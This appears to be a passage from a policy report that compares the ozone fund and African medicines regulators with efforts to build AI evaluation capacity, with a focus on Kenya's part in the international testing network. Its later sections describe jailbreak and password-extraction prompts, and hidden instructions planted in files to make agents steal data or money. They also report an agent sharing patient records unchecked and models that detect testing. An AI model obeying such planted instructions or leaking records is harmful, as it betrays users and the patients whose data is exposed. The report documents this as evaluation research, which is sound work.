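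The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. TEAP assumed that all 19 developing countries that had not ratified the HFC cuts by April 2026 would do so by 2029, and the fund could not spend all the money it already had. But governments agree on the size of assessed contributions, and they cut new money by almost a third even though payment is obligatory.

### How much the fund explains

The ozone treaty had several advantages over the climate convention. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them developed substitutes, so they could profit from a ban. Governments knew which chemicals they had to replace and roughly what it would cost. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the 1990 London amendment describes the amount of money needed as "predictable", which is not true of climate change or AI evaluation. The phase-out went faster and cost less than the negotiators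 had expected, according to *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

It is therefore hard to tell how much the fund achieved. By the time developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, rich countries had already switched. A Thai factory that exported refrigerators to rich countries would have had to change its product with or without a grant. The fund's accounting makes no allowance for this. The fund puts its cost at seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, and the total avoided between 1995 and 2021 at 51.1 billion tonnes. Multiplying the two gives about $3.6 billion, which is nearly everything the fund has paid out, so it seems to have credited itself with every avoided tonne.

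A proper comparison would need similar countries that got no help, and there are hardly any. The case for the fund is weakest for exporting factories and strongest on two points. First, China and India joined the treaty only after its members had created the fund, and the treaty might have failed without them. Second, there was no commercial reason to set up an office and a licensing system in a country that used 20 tonnes of refrigerant a year.

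The fund was also much better at helping companies that used the chemicals than companies that made them. A refrigerator factory could buy its new machines from competing suppliers, who were willing to train its staff, and some of the substitutes had no patent. But Indian companies that wanted to make HFC-134a, a main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, had great difficulty getting a licence. The owners of the process asked for far more money than the Indian companies thought it was worth, or wanted a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on exports. Korean companies reported similar trouble. An Indian company eventually developed its own process with a state laboratory.

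The treaty requires its members to take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes under fair and most favourable conditions, and the fund may pay for patents and royalties. But that duty binds only governments, and the companies that owned the process did not want new competitors. According to the panel's report, there were few formal technology transfer agreements under the Protocol, although the fund was a key factor in the transfer that did take place. A fund for AI evaluation could likewise pay for staff and computing time, but it could not force a developer to give a foreign ministry access to an unreleased model.

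## Medicines regulators: learning to assess products made elsewhere

A medicines regulator can make a foreign company hand over its test data, because the company may not sell the medicine until the regulator approves it. The ozone fund had no such power over the owners of CFC substitutes. In other respects, regulating medicines is much like testing foreign AI models, since the products are complex and their makers are mostly abroad and know far more about them than the regulator does. The World Health Organization points out that patients and health workers usually can't judge the quality of a medicine themselves. Most people who ask a model for medical advice can't judge its answers either. This is the closest of the older cases to AI testing, and one of the more encouraging, because several very poor countries have built competent medicines regulators despite these difficulties.

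### Four levels of maturity

WHO began assessing regulators in 1997, at first only for vaccines, according to PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*. (PAHO is WHO's regional office for the Americas.) The current tool has about 300 indicators, and WHO developed it with support from the Gates Foundation. They cover nine areas, including the approval of products, factory inspections, laboratory testing, oversight of clinical trials, and the search for bad products already on sale. A regulator usually scores itself first. WHO and outside experts then do a formal assessment, and the gaps they find go into a development plan. The result is one of four levels:

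- Level 1: some elements of a regulatory system exist.
- Level 2: the system performs its essential functions only in part.
- Level 3: the system is stable, works well and is integrated.
- Level 4: the system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

According to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*, a level 3 regulator in a country that makes vaccines publishes its licensing requirements, evaluates clinical performance, inspects factories regularly, uses a national control laboratory, checks batches before release and monitors how vaccines perform in use. These tasks are demanding for a poor country, but the Gates Foundation describes level 3 as the minimum for local oversight.

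In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to the WHO release *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, published on WebWire.

| Country | Reached level 3 | Least developed country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 2018 | Yes |
| Ghana | By March 2022 | No |
| Egypt and Nigeria | March 2022 | No |
| South Africa | 2022 | No |
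| Zimbabwe | By June 2024 | No |
| Rwanda and Senegal | By January 2025 | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Second half of 2025 | Yes |
| Mozambique | August 2026 | Yes |

Of the ten, only South Africa is clearly too rich to count as a lower-income state. The ten results are not quite equivalent, because WHO scores medicines and vaccines separately. South Africa's level covers vaccines, as Egypt's did at first, according to EMPHNET's *Egypt and Nigeria medicines regulators achieve high maturity level in WHO classification*. In Asia, Viet Nam is at level 3 for vaccines, according to WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*.

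WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) covers 47 African countries, not including Egypt. After nine years of the regional strategy, 37 of them were still at level 1. WHO had formally assessed only 15 of the 47, so many of the low scores must come from regulators' assessments of themselves. Kenya, despite its work on AI safety, is not among the ten countries above level 1.

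Some governments have a commercial reason to invest in reaching level 3. WHO approval of a vaccine gives its maker access to international buyers, but a company can apply only if its home regulator is at that level or WHO otherwise considers the regulator functional. Ethiopia wants to become a manufacturing centre, and its factories now supply over 40% of its medicines, according to the World Bank's *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future* (2026). A state that only uses AI models lacks this incentive because it has no export industry whose sales depend on its evaluators.

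WHO also has a conflict of interest, because it helps regulators close their gaps and then decides whether they have closed them, as it did in Mozambique. A new group of independent experts now checks whether WHO's findings support each recommendation, and Mozambique was among its first cases. The group also recommended that South Africa keep its level after a fresh assessment, so a country cannot assume it will hold level 3 permanently.

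### How Tanzania's regulator pays its way

Tanzania's regulator was the first in Africa to reach level 3. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems* counts one regulator at that level in the region in 2018, although the 2025 progress report counts two for that year. By 2018 Tanzania was assessing some medicines jointly with its East African neighbours. It also takes part in a similar scheme in southern Africa, has a laboratory that meets WHO's standards, and ratified the treaty for a continental agency in 2024.

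It has 1.76 staff per million inhabitants, compared with 30 in Egypt. By its own figures, it still approved 359 generic medicines in 2023, taking 85 days on average. It holds assessment sessions every two months and brings in outside reviewers to keep its backlog down. Of six African regulators at level 3 that supplied comparable information, it was the only one that published its assessment reports.

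Foreign help went largely into training staff. WHO supported the training of at least 673 regulatory staff from 39 African countries between 2018 and 2024, or about 17 per country. Tanzania and the other five also send staff on placements with other regulators, where they can pick up tacit knowledge that a course would miss.

Tanzania still has too few assessors. Most assessors at African regulators are pharmacists, who can handle generics, but reviewing a new drug also requires toxicologists who can interpret animal studies. Reaching level 3 also does not guarantee fast reviews. Zimbabwe's regulator is at the same level, but its full reviews of generics took 31 months on average in 2023.

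The Tanzanian government provides only 12% of the regulator's income, and most of the rest comes from companies' application fees. This may be the most important difference from the ozone offices, which still depend on recurring foreign grants. The regulator can charge these fees because nobody may sell a medicine without its approval. An AI evaluator could not charge similar fees if developers did not need its approval.

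Fees have drawbacks too. They make a regulator depend on the industry it oversees, though less so if applicants pay whether or not their product is approved. They also work best in large markets. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines*, which compared six southern African countries, found that those with the largest populations and the lowest fees received the most applications. A small country that raised its fees to hire toxicologists might receive fewer applications.

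### Sharing the work

Regulators can rely on work done by others. Under prequalification, WHO assesses a product's data, inspects the factory and lists the product if it passes. Large international buyers and national regulators use the list. In WHO's collaborative registration procedure, the manufacturer allows WHO to share its assessment with a national regulator, which uses it to make its own decision. Nigeria and Namibia joined in 2012, Mozambique in 2013 and Nepal in 2022, according to WHO (2023).

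Countries can also assess a medicine together. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded ZaZiBoNa in 2013 and named it after the first two letters of each country. They had large backlogs and kept losing staff, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* explains the procedure:

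1. The company applies to at least two of the countries and pays each one's fee.
2. A lead assessor and a second assessor review the data.
3. Assessors from all the active countries discuss the report.
4. The group produces a recommendation and a single list of questions for the company.
5. Each country makes its own decision, because no regional law allows a joint one.

All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now belong to the region's joint scheme for assessing medicines, but only nine are active members, who must be able to assess data and inspect factories. The countries that most need help therefore take the least part in the work that would teach them the most. East Africa has dealt with this better by pairing weaker regulators with stronger ones on factory inspections.

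Reliance means using another regulator's assessment in reaching one's own decision. It has two main forms. In a verification, the regulator mostly checks that the product is the same one that WHO or a trusted regulator approved. In an abridged review, it also does its own assessment of selected parts of the data. In both cases the regulator remains responsible for the decision, as WHO (2026) makes clear in its list of trusted regulators of medical devices.

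The African Medicines Agency is meant to organise this work across the continent. African leaders adopted its treaty in 2019, and the agency has operated since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). WHO's July 2025 list of ratifications did not include Nigeria or South Africa, two of the continent's largest medicines markets.

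The African Medicines Agency gives scientific opinions, which countries are free to ignore. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *The African Medicines Agency*, contrast this with the European Union, where a central approval is binding in every member state. They argue that respect for sovereignty was critical to getting the treaty ratified, and they are probably right. The drawback is that a company still needs a separate decision from each country. Delese Mimi Darko, who heads the agency, writes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that a vaccine manufacturer asked her whether the agency could spare companies from having to get these separate decisions.

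It is also expensive to staff. The plan was to start with 43 people and add 150 by 2030, and the staff budget for eight months of 2025 was $7.57 million. If that covers all 43 posts, it comes to about $176,000 per post for the eight months, including recruitment and allowances. The backers of a proposed African AI safety institute should expect similar costs if they want an international staff.

### Does sharing speed up approval?

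There is fairly good evidence that joint assessment has become faster, but weaker evidence that it does better than a competent national regulator. Pink Sheet's *African Regulatory Harmonization Project Cuts Drug Approval Times And Saves Scarce Resources* (2017) reported that an East African pilot had cut reviews from one or two years to a median of seven months. A later review, cited in allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026), found that the median for East African joint assessments fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since 553 days is about 18 months, more than twice the pilot's median. The pilot covered only some branded medicines, and the two accounts may also have counted time differently, for instance the time companies spent answering questions.

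Even 259 days is three times as long as Tanzania needed for a generic when working alone. The comparison is rough because the medicines may differ, but joint assessment probably saves a strong regulator little time. It saves time for countries that would otherwise take years.

ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021 and took a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. That was much faster than some members' national procedures. But patients benefit only when their own country approves the medicine, and in Mozambique the final authorisation step alone took more than 180 days.

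Three regulators' own figures for 2023 allow a more direct test, because they separate full reviews from reviews that relied on someone else's work.

| Regulator | Full review of generics | Abridged review of generics | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 56 days | 116 days | 128 days |
| South Africa | 240 working days | 232 working days | 146 working days |
| Zimbabwe | 31 months | 24 months | 10 months |

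Reliance saved a lot of time in Zimbabwe, some in South Africa and apparently none in Ghana. The Ghanaian result may be due to chance, since only three products went through verification there, or to the wait for the trusted authority's report, which several African regulators complained about. South Africa saved far more time on new drugs, which took 243 working days with a full review and 32 with verification. So reliance seems to help most where the regulator is slow or the product is difficult, and both would usually be true when a ministry tests an AI model for the first time.

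For the continental agency there is only a pilot, which began in 2023. Companies put forward 64 products, and the organisers chose 24. Three dropped out because they broke the pilot's terms. By the end of October 2025, 12 had received a positive opinion, two had received a negative one, and seven had to wait for the next phase. The 12 took between 194 and 208 days, just inside the target of 210, but this range excludes the seven unfinished cases, which are likely to be the slow ones. The pilot also drew on 78 assessors and 72 inspectors from national regulators. Darko co-wrote the review that reports these results, and its lead author works for the programme that ran the pilot. The results do show that African regulators can jointly inspect factories in India, Switzerland and the United States.

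### What reliance misses

The case for relying on another regulator's assessments is that experts are scarce. If Tanzania has only a few people who can interpret animal studies, they shouldn't repeat work that a larger agency has already done well. A regulator that refused to rely on anyone would have longer queues or more superficial reviews.

But a regulator that relies on others also accepts their choice of questions. The authorities with WHO's highest recognition are mostly in rich places. They include the United States, the European network and Singapore, and more recently Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Awards Top-Level Recognition to Regulatory Authorities in Canada, UK and Japan*. Each assesses the products companies want to sell in its own market and weighs the risks for its own patients. A British assessor has little reason to ask how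 a tablet keeps in a clinic without air conditioning, or works in patients who often also have malaria.

Reliance also doesn't detect problems that arise after a medicine is approved. WHO collected 1,700 samples in surveys in 2019 and 2020. It comprehensively tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs, and 190 of them (43%) had quality problems. It isn't clear how WHO chose the 437, so that share may well be too high an estimate for the market as a whole. A foreign approval doesn't protect against fake medicines or batches that spoil in storage, so somebody has to buy samples locally and test them. WHO found that 46 of the 47 countries could assess a product's quality, but only 25 regularly checked what was on sale. Donors have supported joint assessments, though too unreliably to keep them regular, and shared reviews don't replace local checks of medicines on sale.

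AI evaluation has a similar division. A Rwandan ministry could reasonably rely on a British test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since the model contains the same knowledge in Kigali as in London, though its safeguards may be weaker in Kinyarwanda. It could not rely on a British test of medical advice, because a test in English would not have revealed, for example, that Meditron was unusable in Kinyarwanda. The ministry could sensibly use foreign results about the model itself and have local staff assess language, clinical practice and what happens once people use it.

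### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference between medicines and AI models is that a state can more easily refuse a medicine. Medicines have to pass through customs and pharmacies, while anyone with a phone can reach a model hosted abroad. A ministry can decline to buy a model for its clinics, but it can't easily stop patients from asking a chatbot about their symptoms.

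Medical device law might give regulators the missing power over tools that clinicians use. The share of countries in WHO's African region with an authority mandated to regulate devices rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025. But Kenya's regulator decided that the AI assistant at Penda Health was outside its remit, and WHO reports that African regulators have limited capacity to oversee innovative products of any kind. One of the continental agency's seven new expert committees covers devices and "emerging technologies", so it could at least help countries agree on which AI tools need approval.

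Even for medicines, threatening to refuse a product has little effect if the country's market is small. Some of the southern African regulators had received no applications for new drugs in two years. A company that finds a country's requirements too burdensome can choose not to sell there, and an AI developer could do the same. Companies would find it harder to ignore several countries that agreed to refuse products together, but the members of the African agency have not agreed to do so.

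Regulators also know what data to demand. Companies submit the data in a common five-part format, so an assessor in Tanzania reads much the same kind of file as one in Canada. AI developers, by contrast, largely decide what to test and publish. A law that let a ministry demand a developer's results would be of limited use until evaluators agreed on what those results should contain.

The tests behind the data are settled as well. For a generic, the main one is usually a bioequivalence study, which checks whether the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original. An assessor who learns to interpret these studies can use the skill for decades. AI evaluators are still working out what to measure, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Even with settled methods, countries can still depend on others to run the tests. Eastern and southern Africa have few places that can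 run bioequivalence studies, so local manufacturers pay for tests overseas and wait longer for approval, according to Xinhua's *Harmonized regulatory frameworks urged in Africa to advance pharmaceutical self-reliance* (2026).

Finally, medicines change more slowly than AI models. A generic antibiotic may stay on sale for decades, so a joint assessment that takes a year is tolerable, but a year would often be too long for an AI model. African countries that want to test models jointly would do better to share questions, grading criteria and trained graders, so that each new version needs only another run of the test.

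## Kenya in the international network of government AI evaluators

Kenya already shares questions, grading guides and graders, though with richer countries rather than its neighbours. It is the only African member of the Network, and Kenyans have graded two of the Network's tests in Kiswahili. Singapore designed and ran both tests, so it is less clear what Kenya could now do without Singapore's help.

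### From San Francisco to San Diego

The United States hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and was the Network's first chair. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on a single model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". At the meeting, delegates spent two days on synthetic content, foundation model testing and the risks of advanced AI, according to Mabonga's article for Kenya's government news agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

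In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They also narrowed their focus to the science of measuring AI, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

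American policy also changed in June 2025, when the US Commerce Secretary told the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help industry develop voluntary standards. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the centre's parent agency, NIST, says that the centre takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". With these aims, the centre may well be generous to Kenya, but its generosity would depend on American foreign policy.

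Neither government's announcement mentions money for poorer members. The ozone fund, by contrast, pays for a small office in nearly every developing country.

### What Kenya has behind its seat

Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country at the founding meeting. President William Ruto had appointed him in March 2024. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, places his office within both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. His United Nations biography, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (ECOSOC, 2025), mentions only the Office of the President.

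Much of the work of Kenya's Office of the Special Envoy on Technology is diplomacy. Its *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) covers meetings with Danish, Finnish and Italian diplomats, talks with Uber and Oracle, and plans for a food trade fair. Its Action Lab team had helped to pick 17 AI projects from a list of 40, some of them on trust and safety, and was discussing a planned AI Safety Prize Challenge with the Centre for AI Security and Access. The newsletter does not mention the Network's tests, though the full reports on both Kiswahili tests came out that month. It also does not give the office's staff numbers, budget or legal mandate. One newsletter is weak evidence, but it suggests that testing models is not the office's daily work.

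Kenya does not appear to have a standing AI safety institute. The test reports credit their Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI", but they describe the participants as a mixture of institutes and "government mandated offices", and Kenya's participant seems to be one of these offices. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi, reviews the bodies that govern AI in Kenya. The Cabinet set up a committee on AI in June 2026, and a draft policy proposes a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the ICT ministry. None of these is an AI safety institute. The ICT ministry also leads the national AI strategy, according to OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030*. The envoy's office therefore represents Kenya in the Network while the ICT ministry leads on policy, though the Action Lab helps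 draft it.

Legal authority is also weak. The International Science Council (2026) reported that Kenya had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. The Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 is meant to change that. The council also found that foreign grants and multinational companies fund most AI research in Kenya, which is a poor basis for a steady budget. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* calls Kenya's membership an encouraging first step but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported models.

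Computing power may be the easiest gap to fill. Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plans to install 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors in Kenya, far more than a test in Kiswahili needs.

A member can also take part without employing all the experts itself. For the language test, Australia used researchers from five outside organisations, including its national science agency and a university (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Kenya could do the same. The researchers who tested five models on scenarios from 145 Kenyan nurses arguably have more evaluation experience than the office that represents Kenya in the Network.

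### The chat test

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a test of whether models' safeguards hold in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members did the work in the months before February 2025. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and took 699 English prompts from existing test sets:

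- 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions
- 148 prompts on privacy
- 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime

One jailbreak prompt contained an instruction not to reveal the password "Delta012", some quiz questions and then a request for the password. A model replied in French that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The Kenyan graders saw a model make a similar mistake in Kiswahili.

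According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Singapore worked on the method with the other members. It then ran the prompts through the models in all ten languages, had another AI model grade the answers, and wrote the guide for the human graders. Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Japan's team reports translating one of the three test sets into ten languages, so some of the Kiswahili prompts may have come from Japan. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers by hand and wrote the chapter on them. Australia and Japan also ran the models themselves, in Mandarin and Japanese, but the report does not mention Kenya doing so.

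On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. They did worst on jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

The choice of model mattered more in Kiswahili than these averages suggest, because the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry would want to know which model was safer, but Vij and colleagues call them only "Model A" and "Model B" in the results.

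The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. According to the Japanese team, the human graders could see the automated grades while they worked, and graders who are unsure tend to accept a grade they have already seen. The closer agreement in Kiswahili might therefore mean that the automated grader was good at the language, or that the human graders deferred to it.

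### The agent test

In a later exercise, the members tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a banking service to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the results. The United Kingdom led a part on cyberattacks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped.

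The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by sending private information to a different person with the same name as the intended recipient.

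Kenya had a larger role this time. It wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and their simulated tools. Singapore again ran the main test, and Kenya graded the Kiswahili results. The report does not name the two models, a large closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight model (B).

| Kiswahili tasks | Number | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request, fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
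| Malicious request, leaks | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction, leaks | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| Ordinary but risky request, leaks | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| **All** | **156** | **51%** | **20%** |

The agents did not do unusually badly in Kiswahili. Across all the languages, Model A passed about 46% of tasks and Model B about 23%. These rates are low, but an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, either because it refused a harmless request or because it could not use the tools. Korea's team therefore recommended reporting refusals separately.

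In one failure directly relevant to a health ministry, Model A complied with a Kiswahili request to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who the recipient was or whether the patients had agreed.

The table in the Kenyan chapter does not really support its conclusion that models are worse at detecting fraud than at protecting sensitive data, particularly in Kiswahili. The chapter bases this on overall pass rates of 32% for fraud and 38% for leaks. But 64 of the 77 fraud tasks were openly malicious, the hardest kind for the models, compared with only 29 of the 79 leak tasks. When the request was openly malicious, both models did better on fraud than on leaks. Seah and colleagues warn elsewhere in the report that the two risks had different mixtures of tasks. This mistake is easy to make, and people learn to avoid mistakes like it by working with experienced evaluators.

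Automated grading did much worse than in the chat test. Two AI models graded the agents, and each disagreed with the Kenyan graders on about two tasks in five. The better one disagreed with them on 30% of the fraud tasks and 45% of the leak tasks. Australia's team reported that, in English, the same model disagreed with human graders on only 12% of the fraud tasks and 20% of the leak tasks. Agents are harder to grade than chat answers, which probably explains part of the increase. But Singapore had also moved the automated grades off the human graders' main sheet, so disagreement in the chat test may have been low partly because seeing those grades influenced the human graders.

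The human grades are also open to doubt. In the chat test, Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reviewed the grades again. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English grades in the agent test, but the report describes no such check for Kiswahili. Kenya may be the only Network member with enough fluent speakers to do one. Tanzania could provide a second opinion, but it is not a member.

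### What stayed in Kenya

The most valuable thing Kenya kept is probably the experience of a few people. The same four apparently Kenyan names are listed among the contributors to both tests, with no employers given. These four moved from grading other people's questions to writing some of their own. Their chapter on the chat test has no figures, but their chapter on the agent test has tables of pass rates and disagreements, though Singapore supplied a calculator for these. If the four are consultants or on loan from other jobs, Kenya could lose this experience quickly.

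The Kiswahili prompts from the chat test also remain available in a public repository for Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software, so anyone in Kenya or Tanzania can reuse them. The drawback is that developers can train on them, which they can't do with the unpublished Rwandan cases.

The work has had some influence outside the Network. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, cites the chat test in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safeguards can fail in other languages.

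Kenyans have translated or checked prompts, written tasks and graded answers, but the reports do not indicate that they have run a test on their own. This does not yet meet the strict definition of technology transfer.

### Could a small team follow the guide?

In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and test a model in a way that fits the purpose. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, and report each evaluation separately. They should make the main findings easy for policymakers to understand, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. A small team could accept all eight points but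 would learn little from them about how to run an evaluation.

The guide that followed in July 2026 is more practical. A team of four people, like Kenya's, could follow most of it.

| What the guide recommends | How hard it would be for four people |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose and what the test measures | Easy to afford, but needs someone who knows the subject |
| Record the model, provider and settings, and keep full logs | Easy, because free software does much of it |
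| Try a few questions before the full run | Easy, and it saves money |
| Use separate questions for adjusting the test and for the final result | Possible, but needs a large set of questions |
| Run each question several times | Cheap for short answers, expensive for agents |
| Check automated grades against human ones | Possible with a budget for local graders |
| Read transcripts for hidden errors | Slow, and depends heavily on experience |

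The advice on separate questions is hard to follow with only 156 tasks. The guide suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final result as a starting point. That would be between 31 and 47 tasks, so a single task would move the score by two or three percentage points. Grading costs are more manageable. Checking 200 automated grades would cost about $1,800 at the $9.17 per assessment that the Rwandan study paid its doctors.

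The Network's members did not do everything on this list in their joint tests. They mostly relied on a single run in each language and had few human graders, and they acknowledge both as limitations. The tests came before the guide, but it would be unreasonable to expect more of Kenya alone than of the whole group.

The Network's guide leaves open the question a small team would most like answered, which is what it can leave out of an evaluation. It also does not settle whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the approach suggested by France's institute. Evaluators should first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This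 is sensible advice for a ministry choosing between two models for its clinics.

The guide's scope is a bigger problem for Kenya than its cost. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, but omits tests of safeguards and most of the difficulties specific to testing agents, which were the subjects of the two exercises Kenya took part in. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

### What the British and American institutes keep back

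Written guidance is also the easiest to share. The British and American institutes know much more than they publish, because leading developers are based in their countries and sometimes let them test models before release, on terms the companies largely set. At the network's founding meeting, members promised to share research, results and tools only "as appropriate".

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what information would be appropriate to share, considering whether it might belong to a company and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse it.

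| Information | Thurnherr's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the whole Network |
| Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| Results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the Network for now, but perhaps share with trusted allies |

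She argues mostly that sharing would serve British and American interests. Common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to countries with weak rules. Openness would also build trust, and better-equipped partners could take on some of the work.

The security case for withholding information is strongest for detailed evaluation methods. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, evaluators have to get it to reveal dangerous knowledge, and a criminal could use the same techniques. Results can also be sensitive, because they may show a hostile group or rival state which approach is worth trying. Every additional recipient, even a trustworthy one, makes a leak more likely. The institutes also fear losing AI companies' cooperation, which matters a great deal where they have no legal power to demand information.

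Canada's institute argues for "maximum transparency" but would still withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, along with what evaluators learn about jailbreaks, because it is concerned about misuse and about developers training on the questions. Nobody in this debate proposes giving all ten members everything, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

To test medical advice in Kiswahili, Kenya needs little that other Network members would withhold, because the methods are mostly public and the scarce knowledge is in Kenya. For weapons risks, Kenya could rely on British tests, but it might have to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence. By contrast, a medicines regulator that relies on WHO can read WHO's assessment before deciding. AI developers could agree to let Network members read assessments in a similar way, with the most dangerous details removed. Kenya would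 then need someone qualified to read the assessments and a secure place to keep them.

Security does not explain all of the secrecy. The prompts from the chat test, including the jailbreaks, are public, so concealing which model did worse in Kiswahili seems to protect a developer's reputation more than it protects Kenyans. But both models are open-weight and the testing software is free, so a Kenyan team could run the prompts itself to find out which model did worse.

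## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: access and cost

A Kenyan team can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but the most capable models are closed, and their developers decide how much access outsiders get. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside their offices. None of the evaluators they have named is based in a lower-income state. A small unit in such a state could still do much useful testing from outside, probably for less than $1 million a year.

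### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How good and how safe the answers are for ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards off | The worst that the model could help someone do | How the company trains, uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents, training records and staff | Whether the company follows its own safety rules, and whether problems arose in training | Whether outsiders would agree, if they cannot see the evidence |
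| The weights (trained parameters) | What happens inside the model, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | How the company behaves |

A health ministry can answer most of its questions with the first kind, as the Rwandan team mostly did. Often the ministry has more to gain from access to the finished tool than from deeper access to the model, because a test of the model alone would miss the effect of the software around it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

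Interface access alone is not enough to evaluate the most dangerous capabilities. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an interface before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some of METR's 38 selected tasks, drawn from its hardest software tasks, that no public model had solved (METR, 2026). The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

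Tests of a finished model also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo, a safety organisation, also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The argument seems right, although Apollo tests models for AI companies and so has an interest in getting more access.

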